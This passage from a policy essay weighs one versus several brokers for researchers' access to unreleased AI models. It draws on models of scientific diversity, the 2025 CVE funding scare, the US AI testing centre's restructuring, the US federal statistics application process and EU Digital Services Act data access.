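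The models are also fragile. *Division of Cognitive Labor* outlines Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg's criticism that both Kitcher's and Strevens's results depend on assumptions that may not survive small changes. For example, Kitcher's result depends on prize-seekers knowing each method's chance of success and how many others are using it.

Even if the models are right, scarce access limits who can switch methods. Kitcher's chemists can switch whenever they like, but a team that needs an unreleased AI model can switch only if a broker gives it a place. The broker then makes many of the choices that the chemists made for themselves. A wise broker could match the ruler's 70%, while one that admitted only teams using the favourite method would leave the field at 49%.

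### Keeping disagreement alive long enough

Scientists can also start with varied ideas and abandon one too soon. In 1954, an American gastroenterologist examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived there. He had used a stain that shows the species that causes ulcers poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until two scientists revived it in the 1980s. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

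The philosopher Kevin Zollman developed a model of this kind of mistake in papers from 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the simpler version. A group of doctors can use an old treatment, which they know succeeds 50% of the time, or a new one. The new treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. In each round, every doctor runs 1,000 trials of the treatment she currently prefers, then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

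The update follows Bayes' rule. If the new treatment succeeds s times out of 1,000, a doctor multiplies her odds that it is the better one by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2s − 1000)

A doctor is 52% confident in the new treatment. An unlucky result of 480 successes lowers her confidence to 48%, so she goes back to the old treatment. She learns nothing about the new treatment while using the old one. If all the doctors go back, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

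Zollman compared groups in which every doctor sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong, because one unlucky batch of results could turn everyone against the new treatment at once. In a ring, some doctors kept testing the treatment long enough to show that it was better. In the 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubborn doctors could have the same effect. But doctors who were both stubborn and poorly connected might never agree, so he concluded that the benefit comes from temporary disagreement.

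Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings and found that the ring's advantage depends on small groups, little data per round and treatments that are almost equally good. With ten doctors and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and they couldn't detect it at 52.5% or above. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

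Research on unreleased models might fall within the narrow range where the effect appears, since few teams have access and they collect little data. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities the model fits, because it leaves out so much. In any case, they think there are better remedies than keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results, such as having some researchers continue to explore unpopular options or demanding more evidence before anyone drops one. The need for a period of disagreement did hold up in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes a similar case for problem-solving teams in general.

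Brokers therefore have little reason to hide findings from each other. After sharing them, they could still reserve some access for an approach with poor early results, and so could a single broker.

### More owners or more variety?

The Air Force in Nelson's example is one buyer, and Kitcher's ruler is one person. The best-known real case, the American atomic bomb project, also had a single owner. Scherer describes how the authorities initially backed five ways of producing material for the bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. They took four into production and developed two bomb designs. The methods' apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so authorities who had backed only the early favourite could have chosen badly.

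The number of brokers affects the variety of projects only through which projects they choose. In the earlier example of five independent approaches, suppose that three brokers have two places each and that a second team on the same approach adds nothing. If all three brokers back the same two approaches, the chance that at least one works is 19%. If each broker picks two approaches at random, the chance is about 34%. One broker with six places could deliberately cover all five approaches and raise the chance to 41%.

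Competing brokers may well favour the same researchers. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) proves that, in a class of research races, competitors choose projects that are too similar when the winner takes all the reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two teams are using the same method, which has a 30% chance of working for both teams and otherwise works for neither. They would split the prize equally, so each team's expected share is 15% of the prize. If one team switched to an independent method with a 15% chance of working, the chance that somebody succeeds would rise from 30% to 40.5%, so society would want the team to switch. But the switching team's expected share would fall to 12.75%, while its rival's would rise to 27.75%, so neither team wants to be the one that switches.

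Brokers would face the same incentive if funders rewarded whichever broker hosted the big discovery. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a related conclusion, that competing firms may duplicate each other's work too much, even though uncertainty justifies some duplication. AI research also became more concentrated in some respects without a central body controlling access.

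However, Dasgupta and Maskin compare competitors with an ideal planner who knows how the projects' risks are related. A real central broker has a panel with its own opinions, and it can't easily support projects the panel rejects. Suppose the panel thinks reading activations is a dead end. The same panel would choose who gets any places reserved for unpopular ideas, and those places would look more wasteful with every year that passed without a result. A separate broker whose staff believe in the approach wouldn't have to persuade a skeptical panel every year to keep supporting it.

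Diversification is the best reason to think that several brokers would add variety, but it depends on their judges disagreeing. If each of three brokers independently has a 30% chance of backing an unpopular approach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If their judges all come from the same few laboratories and think alike, the chance stays near 30%.

A funder could make disagreement more likely by giving each broker a different mandate. One might back work on models' internals, another might back monitoring, and a third might take any proposals the others had refused on merit. The funder would still choose the variety centrally, but it would have to overrule its own opinions only once, when it set up the brokers, rather than in every round of applications. However, a mandate written this year may leave out an approach invented next year, which is a reason to keep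 the third broker's remit open.

The whole dispute matters only for rationing, since a broker that admitted every safe project would leave the variety to the researchers.

### Thin resources and extra access

Spreading effort can also be a mistake in Kitcher's model. In a second version, a method makes little progress until enough teams are working on it. Suppose again that there are 20 teams and that the two methods' full chances are 50% and 30%. If each method needs only ten teams to reach its full chance, an even split gives an 80% chance of success, compared with 50% for putting every team on method 1. If each needs 20 teams, an even split gives only 40%, so putting every team on method 1 is better.

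Kitcher also notes that in this version a field can get stuck on one method, because a single team that switches achieves almost nothing alone. He suggests that heads of laboratories can help by moving whole groups at once. A broker could similarly give several places to one neglected approach. This would be harder for three brokers with two places each than for one broker with six, unless the three coordinated. Separate facilities would make the problem worse by using money that could have paid for more research.

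The other drawback is that more people would have access they could misuse or lose control of. When the five approaches are independent, the fifth adds 6.6 percentage points to the chance that at least one works. Suppose the fifth approach needs white-box access and raises the chance of a disastrous leak by one percentage point. Backing it is worthwhile only if the leak would do less than 6.6 times as much harm as a working safety method would do good. At a correlation of 0.5, the fifth approach adds only 3.3 points, so the limit falls to 3.3 times.

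Most of that risk comes from the projects themselves, so a single broker that deliberately diversified would face it too. But each extra broker would add some risk, because its staff would also have access and it might approve a project that the others had rightly refused as dangerous.

Both drawbacks are smaller early on. Nelson advised running projects in parallel in the early, cheaper stages of development and narrowing the choice before the expensive ones. In AI safety, many teams could try different approaches on public models or with black-box access, where a mistake by one broker does limited damage. The approaches that looked promising, along with one or two that didn't, could then compete for the few places with white-box access.

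## What is lost when the only broker fails

A sole broker would be a single point of failure, so dividing access among five lines of research would protect none of them if that broker stopped working. It could lose its funding, or a government could give it a different purpose. After a security breach, developers might suspend everyone's access until they knew how the thieves got in. A quarrel with one developer would close off only that company's models. The broker could also stay open while its backlog grew until a decision took a year, by which time the university team's unreleased model would probably be on sale or abandoned.

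### Two brokers that fail together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broker works 95% of the time. Research that depends on it then stops for 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. If a second broker is just as reliable and the two fail independently, both are out of action for

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of the time, which is about 22 hours a year.

Brokers that depend on the same things won't fail independently. They might have the same funder, run their secure enclaves on the same cloud provider, or rely on the same government office to clear staff and visitors. Suppose a shared problem stops both brokers 2% of the time, and their other failures are independent. Each broker still works 95% of the time, but both are down about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as long as if all their failures were independent. Adding a third or fourth broker with the same dependence can't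 reduce that below 2%.

Dependence on the developers is the hardest to remove. A second broker helps if a developer has fallen out with the first, but not if the developer stops admitting outsiders altogether.

The calculation also counts access as available whenever either broker is open. If each has room for only half the projects, the field loses 5% of its places on average, as it would with one broker. Losing them all at once is much less likely with two brokers, but a team whose broker closes loses access unless the other has room.

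The length of each gap matters too. If a broker runs for an average time U between breakdowns and takes an average time D to recover, it is unavailable for a share D / (U + D) of the time. That share is about 5% whether the broker closes for 18 days every year or for a whole year in every twenty. An 18-day closure is a nuisance, but a year-long one could end a research group, because its members' contracts might run out before access returned.

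### A shared catalogue nearly stops

In April 2025, computer security almost lost a service that everyone shared. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that CVE-2024-43573, for example, refers to the same Windows bug everywhere. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. More than 450 organisations, including software companies and national agencies, could assign numbers, but the programme that coordinated them depended on that one contract.

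KrebsOnSecurity's *funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) describes a 15 April letter in which MITRE warned the CVE board that the contract would expire the next day. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE would add no new flaws to it. MITRE expected national databases, security tools and the response to cyberattacks to deteriorate. Matt Tait of the security firm Corellium said companies would have to watch many other sources for news of flaws and might leave hackable software in use for longer.

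CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Government Technology reported that the extension paid for another 11 months. On 16 April, members of CVE's board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had prepared as a possible new home for the programme. Its website held only the announcement, which had no information on who would fund the foundation.

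Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later denied that money had been the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, he blamed "a contract administration issue" and pointed out that the service had never been interrupted. The episode is therefore evidence of how much people depended on CVE, but not of how much harm an outage would have done. His explanation isn't very reassuring, though, because late paperwork could have stopped new entries just as a budget cut could. Several people told KrebsOnSecurity that the programme's funding had been settled only at the last minute in the past.

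### Did Europe build a real backup?

On 16 April, the day after CISA extended the contract, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, announced a decentralised scheme called GCVE. Dulaunoy (2026), a member of the initiative, explains how it works in *GCVE*. Each participating organisation gets its own prefix and assigns numbers under it without asking a central office. Existing CVE numbers go under the prefix 0, so CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224. Users decide which organisations' records to trust. The scheme is meant to complement CVE, but its members could keep numbering new flaws if MITRE stopped.

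The European Union's own database is less independent. A 2022 directive already required it, although CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) presents it as one of the contingency plans that followed the scare. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) examined about 2,800 of its entries, covering flaws that attackers were exploiting and flaws that European authorities had helped to handle. All of them had CVE numbers, and ENISA, the EU agency that runs the database, had coordinated only about 2%. The database could have kept old information available during an American outage, and it has its own numbering to fall back on, but Europe hadn't yet shown that it could manage without CVE numbers.

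Japan and China have also long had national vulnerability databases. The security company VulnCheck took the simplest precaution by reserving blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the system faltered.

By 2026 the immediate danger had passed. CSO Online reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that the CVE board learned in January there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, understood that the programme no longer competed for leftover money and now had a protected place in CISA's budget. But MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, so outsiders can't check how secure the arrangement is.

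Some in Washington wanted a firmer guarantee, and in June DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A legal duty to run an AI access broker would make it harder to close but could also make it harder to change, and the broker would have to change often because AI moves quickly.

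Workload also threatened the programme, which published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, partly because AI was finding more flaws. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes one expert who says that a growing share of new entries don't identify the affected software in a machine-readable form. A broker can keep running while its service gets worse, and money alone wouldn't prevent that. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) notes that many experts had criticised CVE as a single point of failure even after the rescue.

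### What several catalogues cost their users

More catalogues also mean more chances for disagreement. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares severity ratings from the main US government database with ratings from the organisations that assign CVE numbers. It covers 44,180 flaws that both sources had rated on eight components, such as how difficult an attack is. For 194 of the 266 organisations, the two ratings of the median flaw differed on at least one component.

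One such difference, over whether an attack needs a user's help, put the same flaw in two severity classes, which could affect how soon a company fixes it. When Zhang and colleagues trained software to predict severity using one source's ratings and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell by up to 40%.

This measures the drawbacks of duplicate catalogues only indirectly. Single organisations sometimes gave different ratings to flaws they had described in identical words, so merging the catalogues wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues think some of it may be justified, and they found that consistency had improved since 2025. Both sources used CVE numbers, so anyone could see that they disagreed about the same flaw. If each catalogue had only its own numbers, users would first have to work out which entries matched.

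Two access brokers could avoid that extra work by giving each project a number that both recognised. They could then see that they were reviewing the same experiment, even if they judged its risks differently.

Replacing a failed broker would be harder than replacing a failed public catalogue, which anyone can copy and add to. A new broker could not offer access to any models until the developers had checked its security and signed contracts, which could take months.

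### A testing centre with new masters

A broker can also become much less useful to researchers while keeping its staff and budget. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards assessing foreign models and national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), named after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

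The centre had already lost two directors that year. The first was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on what leading models can do. Congress began asking about the lack of published findings in August.

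Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

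The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed any findings, so the feared interference remains unproven. There is better evidence that publication ended, which would matter more to researchers. That loss wouldn't appear in the availability calculation, because the centre stayed open throughout.

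If a body like CAISSI were the only access broker, the university team could get its place, finish its experiment and then be unable to publish. Its question about false answers might also no longer count as a priority. The broker could have had two directors and an acting head before anyone decided an application it received in early April 2026. CAISSI tests models itself and doesn't broker access, so none of this happened to an outside team, but a government broker could go through the same changes.

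### Could anyone else step in?

The UK's AI Security Institute has more money than the American centre, and the White House can't reorganise it. It could replace much of the centre's testing, but it would have less influence over American developers. It would also depend on the same companies' cooperation, so the two bodies aren't as independent as the calculation requires. The British government could also redirect it.

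Private evaluators already offer some protection. METR published its report on Anthropic while the American centre was publishing nothing, and Transluce and Apollo Research had their own agreements with OpenAI, so some information still reached the public. But these evaluators work at the developers' invitation and on their own questions. Neither they nor the British institute would normally give the university team access, so the team would still need someone to take over the broker's job.

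### Cheaper than a second broker

A sole broker could keep a reserve fund to carry it through a late contract or a missed budget. In the invented budget used earlier, a broker with 60 projects spent $24 million a year, so a six-month reserve would cost $12 million once, while a second broker with its own facility and office would add $12 million every year. The broker would need to control the reserve, because otherwise a funder that wanted to close it could take the money back.

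The broker could also put copies of its agreements in escrow, with a third party that would release them under conditions set in advance. Developers would have to accept a clause at the start that lets the agreements pass to another broker. The escrow could include the vetting files of approved teams, so that the new broker wouldn't have to vet those teams again. The third party would have to guard these files well because they would be sensitive.

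Finally, the broker could name a successor. The CVE Foundation had a name and willing people ready on the day, but no known source of money and no contract. A successor would have to be ready in advance, and might practice by running the service for a week each year.

Suppose the broker works for 19 years on average and then takes a year to recover, and that a successor could cut that year to three months. The table compares having this successor with having a second broker that has enough capacity for every project. The last column assumes that two-fifths of the disruption has a cause that would also stop the successor or second broker.

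| Arrangement | Time without access, independent failures | Time without access, some shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| One broker | 5% | 5% |
| One broker with a successor | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Two brokers | 0.25% | 2.1% |

The successor provides most of the benefit. Even compared with a broker that has no protection, a fully independent second broker saves only 4.75% of the year, or about $1.1 million of work in the invented budget. It would cost $12 million, so it would be worthwhile only if the research were worth more than ten times what it costs to run. A year-long closure could do more harm than this estimate counts, because research teams could scatter, but a successor would shorten that closure too.

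Political redirection is harder to prepare for, because a broker that a government has redirected may never admit that it has failed. Its founding agreement could require a handover after events that outsiders can check, such as 60 days without a decision or a finished paper withheld for 90 days. But a government could ignore the agreement, or pressure a successor that it also funded. A second broker with a different funder, preferably in another country, would at least already be operating when that happened.

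## One application, several deciders: access to US federal statistics

In a federated arrangement, several bodies make their own access decisions but share resources such as an application form or a secure facility, so they don't each have to run a complete broker. The fullest working example is the American system for studying confidential government statistics, which include tax records and companies' answers to official surveys. Sixteen agencies hold the data. Researchers apply through one website, and each agency decides who may use its own records.

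Until 2022, each agency had its own application process. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 required them to adopt a common one, with shared criteria, deadlines, published performance figures and a way to appeal against refusals. The White House budget office issued the detailed rules on 8 December 2022 in *Establishment of Standard Application Process Requirements on Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (Young, 2022), and the shared portal opened the same day.

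### From catalogue to decision

Suppose an economist wants to know why some factories survive foreign competition while others close. She can search a catalogue on the Standard Application Process portal by topic, agency or keyword. The catalogue describes 1,564 confidential datasets, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process for all the agencies. The catalogue doesn't include the data themselves, so she can find out whether suitable records exist before anyone has vetted her.

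She then fills in the common form, and the agency that owns the data has its staff review the form against shared criteria, which *Appendix C* reprints from the budget office's memo. For example, the project must have a statistical purpose, and the proposed use must fit what the agency told people when it collected their data.

The agency has 12 weeks to decide, or 24 weeks if several agencies must approve the project. No limit applies when somebody outside the system, such as a state government, must also agree. From the launch to the end of 2025, reviews took an average of 75 days for one agency, 115 days for several and 196 days when outsiders were involved.

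If the agency refuses, the economist can appeal, but she can't apply to a more lenient agency, because no other agency can release those records. The agencies are therefore more like specialist brokers than rivals, and they have little reason to lower their standards to attract applicants. The portal also publishes each agency's approval figures, so researchers can see which agencies refuse most often.

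Researchers had submitted 1,191 applications by the end of 2025, excluding those they later withdrew. Only 17 asked for data from two or more agencies, and five agencies had received no applications. So far, the common form has mostly saved researchers from learning a new procedure for each agency. Few have used it to avoid submitting the same proposal several times, which is the benefit a team studying several developers' models would need.

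The agencies have found it harder to share vetting than to share an application form. NCSES's *2023 SAP Annual Report* explains that the 2022 memo asked for recommendations on how agencies could accept each other's security checks, because repeating them burdened both sides. At the end of 2025, a working group was still responsible for developing those recommendations, and combining the agencies' security training was a goal for 2026 and beyond. The sixteen agencies belong to one government, so mutual recognition among competing AI companies will probably take some time too.

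### Four agencies stop

In 2025, four of the sixteen agencies paused their reviews, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets. They blamed shortages of staff and other resources:

- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March.
- The statistics division of the tax service postponed its yearly application window. A freeze on personnel work meant that it couldn't bring in the researchers it had approved in 2024.
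- The office that runs the national survey of drug use paused new applications in June and planned to start again in January 2026.
- In July, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to everything except six datasets from its surveys of young people. It cancelled most of the pending and ongoing projects that used the suspended data.

The remaining agencies could carry on, whereas a sole broker in the same position might have stopped all access. But a researcher who needed education records couldn't get them from the Census Bureau instead. Similarly, access to one developer's models is no substitute for access to another's.

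The legal deadlines didn't keep the four agencies open. Under the memo, when an agency breaks the rules, the budget office works with it until it complies. That led to notices on the portal, emails to the affected researchers and regular progress reports. New applications fell to 317 in 2025, about 27% below the average for the previous two years.

Average review times did not reflect much of this disruption. Reviews by a single agency took 53 days on average in 2025, well within the limit, while tax researchers with approved projects were still waiting to begin. An access broker should therefore publish both how long teams wait for a decision and how long they wait to start work.

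Some of the shared parts proved fragile too. NCSES is part of the National Science Foundation, which paused communications with the public in January 2025. The pause stopped the whole system's newsletter, public webinars and listening sessions, and was still in force a year later.

NCSES reopened the portal contract to competition and chose a new company in September 2025. Garnier (2026) reports in *One Front Door, Years in the Making* that the University of Michigan kept the old site running until its replacement went live in June 2026. Having contractors compete to be the only provider seems to suit a website better than a secure building, because a new contractor can build its own site and copy the records across.

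### Many rooms with the same rules

Approval doesn't entitle the economist to a copy of the data. She may have to work in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure site that the Census Bureau runs with a university or another host. The centres take applications through the shared portal, according to Penn State.

The Census Bureau created a unit for this kind of research in 1982, but outsiders had to travel to its headquarters near Washington. Between 1994 and 2019, the bureau opened 31 centres around the country. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) describes how they work. Each has controlled doors, security cameras and a Census employee on site. The data stay on the bureau's servers, and researchers analyse them through a secure terminal. Every researcher passes a security check, swears an oath of confidentiality and then faces the same legal penalties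 as the bureau's employees. The bureau reviews all results before they leave the centre.

The hosts share the costs. Nagaraj and Tranchero use an upper estimate of $185,000 a year for running a centre, not counting the space. Nearby universities often form a consortium to split the cost. Researchers at these universities usually pay nothing for access, while others usually pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

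A centre can be this cheap because it is a guarded room with terminals, and the bureau stores the data and runs the computations elsewhere. A secure AI site could save money in the same way if developers kept their models on their own machines.

Several other agencies also offer their data through the centres, so projects approved by different data owners can use the same rooms. Running the facility is separate from deciding who gets access, an arrangement that seemed to suit a secure AI site. In 2019 the Census Bureau also began letting selected researchers work remotely, provided they didn't use tax records, and it expanded the scheme during the pandemic.

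### What happened when a centre opened nearby

Nagaraj and Tranchero used the gradual opening of the centres to measure how access affects research. They followed 10,060 mainly empirical economists from 1990 to 2019. They compared the change in each economist's output after a centre opened at their university with the change over the same years among economists at similarly ranked universities without a centre.

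Use of the confidential data more than doubled from a very low level. The economists also published about 18% more papers in leading journals, and government reports and other policy documents cited their work more often. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that spending on a centre produces 1.7 to 6.5 times as many additional publications as spending the same amount on research grants, though valuing publications involves a lot of guesswork.

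With a new centre, 1,000 economists would publish about six more papers a year that used the data, and 23 more papers in leading journals. Direct use can therefore explain only about a quarter of the gain. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the data, the estimated gains fell by 21–25%.

They attribute the rest to economists learning from colleagues' results and then taking up similar questions and methods. The gains appeared only among economists who had colleagues using the centres or who cited research done there. That fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because economists who cite this research may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

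Several checks make it less likely that the results come from host universities investing more in economics generally. The economists' output wasn't already rising before the centres opened, and theoretical economists, who had little use for the data, gained nothing. Economists at nearby universities that didn't host the centre gained too. The timing also depended partly on geography, because the National Science Foundation wanted to spread centres around the country. Stanford waited until 2010 because Berkeley already had one.

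The benefits went mostly to researchers with money or a centre close by. More than five miles from the host university, the data's users were mainly people with outside funding, who could pay an assistant to work in the centre. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, report that 59% of papers using confidential Census data had an author who had already published in a top-five economics journal, compared with 38% of other papers. One administrator told them that an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. An access broker with a single site could therefore exclude many people by discouraging them from applying.

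The study is evidence for having more places to work, but not for having more bodies that approve projects, because opening another centre didn't add one. It also gives some reason to doubt that wider access will make research more varied, since economists near a new centre did more work on topics associated with its data, with no clear increase in other topics.

### European data, Irish decisions

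The American agencies own the data they share. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers private companies that would often prefer not to share their data, so in that respect it is a closer comparison for AI developers.

Article 40(4) of the Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections. Each member country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinators share a portal that the European Commission created to make the process consistent.

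In the EU, researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its European base. If they apply at home, their coordinator makes an initial assessment and passes it on. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that the platform's home country always makes the final decision. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland, so most applications are decided in the same place wherever they are submitted. In the American process, by contrast, researchers all apply through one entry point and many different bodies make the decisions.

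In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how this affected their team of three from two Dutch universities, who wanted TikTok data to study whether paid political content had distorted Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

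The application failed on five of seven counts, including security and independence from commercial interests. The team members worked full time at universities, but they hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. The Irish coordinator accepts only English and Irish, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Goanta and Iamnitchi had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion.

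The team accepts much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, and treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work, so less experienced applicants would probably have found applying even harder.

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, almost 11 months after the portal opened, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference that the coordinators still hadn't approved anyone, according to *Making Meaningful Use of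 the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

Concentrating decisions in Ireland is only one possible cause. The European system is new, whereas some American agencies had been admitting researchers for decades before they adopted a common form. Many of the applications may also have been incomplete. But the structure does create extra work, because two authorities assess the same proposal. The Irish coordinator expects so many applications that it encourages researchers to apply in their own country first. This gives it some help reviewing them, but it still has to make every decision. Researchers who want to compare several platforms must also submit a separate application for each one.

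The Act does let the European Commission fine companies that don't comply, a power the American budget office lacks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision's lessons for research access. However, the access part of the case concerned public data. As of mid-September, the coordinators had approved no requests for non-public data, so platforms had no approved requests to refuse.

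Bruns reports that ChatGPT now also falls under the Act, as a search engine, so researchers might be able to request data about how it affects elections or children. The university team's question is unlikely to qualify, because an unreleased model has no public users and the team is studying how models work rather than a risk to European society.

### What could developers copy?

A statistical agency has a legal duty to consider the economist's application, but a developer can ignore the university team's. A common form would make applying easier without obliging developers to consider applications. A law could impose that duty, but the American pauses and the European delays suggest that it would also require enough paid reviewers and a penalty for missing deadlines. Without a law, developers could promise to answer within 12 weeks and let the office that runs the form publish how often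 they met that deadline.

The catalogue would need some changes because developers won't list secret models by name. Weller points out that researchers using Article 40 have to guess what data the platforms hold. To let the team know what to ask for, developers could instead list kinds of access, such as "activations from selected layers of a model in internal use", without revealing anything about the model.

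The oath would be harder to copy. By law, a researcher who reveals confidential Census data can face the same penalties as a government employee. Without a similar law, a developer would have to rely on a contract.

Developers should not copy the Census Bureau's rule, set by law, that it can admit outside researchers only if their work benefits its own data programmes. That might be reasonable for a public agency, but a company with the same rule could refuse any study likely to embarrass it.

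Reviewing the results would also be harder. The Census Bureau has decades of practice checking whether a table or estimate could reveal something about a particular person or company. A developer would have to judge whether a set of activations could help someone copy its model or remove its safeguards, and there is no established test for that. Until there is one, the team might have to do most of its analysis inside the secure system and take out only summaries.

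### One form for the university team

Suppose the university team wants to look for its pattern in unreleased models from five developers. (The numbers here are invented.) Each application takes 60 hours to prepare, including 50 for the general parts, such as the method and security plan, and 10 for questions about that developer's model. Five separate applications would take 300 hours, but with a common form the team would write the general parts only once and finish in 100.

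One access broker would then check the team's identities, employers and security training, and the developers would accept the result for a year. If there were several brokers, the office that ran the form could assign one at random. The broker would share the facts it established and the dates it checked them, but would not recommend approval or refusal. Each developer could still ask about anything that mattered only to it, such as a team member's past work for a rival.

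If developers accepted each other's checks, the security risk would change. Suppose an impostor applies to all five developers and each check has a 2% chance of missing them. With one shared check, the impostor has a 2% chance of getting past all five developers. With five independent checks, the impostor has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of getting past at least one developer, but would rarely get past more than one. The average number of developers the impostor gets past is 0.1 in both cases.

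Whether a shared check is safer than separate checks depends on how much harm each additional theft would add. If one stolen frontier model would do nearly as much damage as five, the shared check is better because it lowers the chance that any model is stolen. If each extra theft would add as much harm as the first, the two approaches are about equally safe. A developer could reduce its own risk with a short second check before granting white-box access.

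The developers, or the brokers they had chosen to decide for them, would then decide separately, unlike hospitals under the single-board rule. If each of the five developers has an independent 30% chance of agreeing, the team has an 83% chance of getting access to at least one model and a 47% chance of getting access to at least two. A single body deciding for all five, with the same 30% chance of agreeing, would give the team either every model or none. The team would get access to an average of 1.5 models in both cases, but it is much more likely to get at least one if the decisions are separate.

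The team should therefore plan a study that would still be useful with only one or two of the models. If a developer asked for changes, the team could make them for that developer's model alone, though this might make the results harder to compare.

Developers would have to give reasons for refusing, and the team could ask an independent panel for a second opinion. Without a law, the panel couldn't overrule the developer, but it could publish its opinion with secret details removed. The office could also report how many applications each developer had refused and on which topics.
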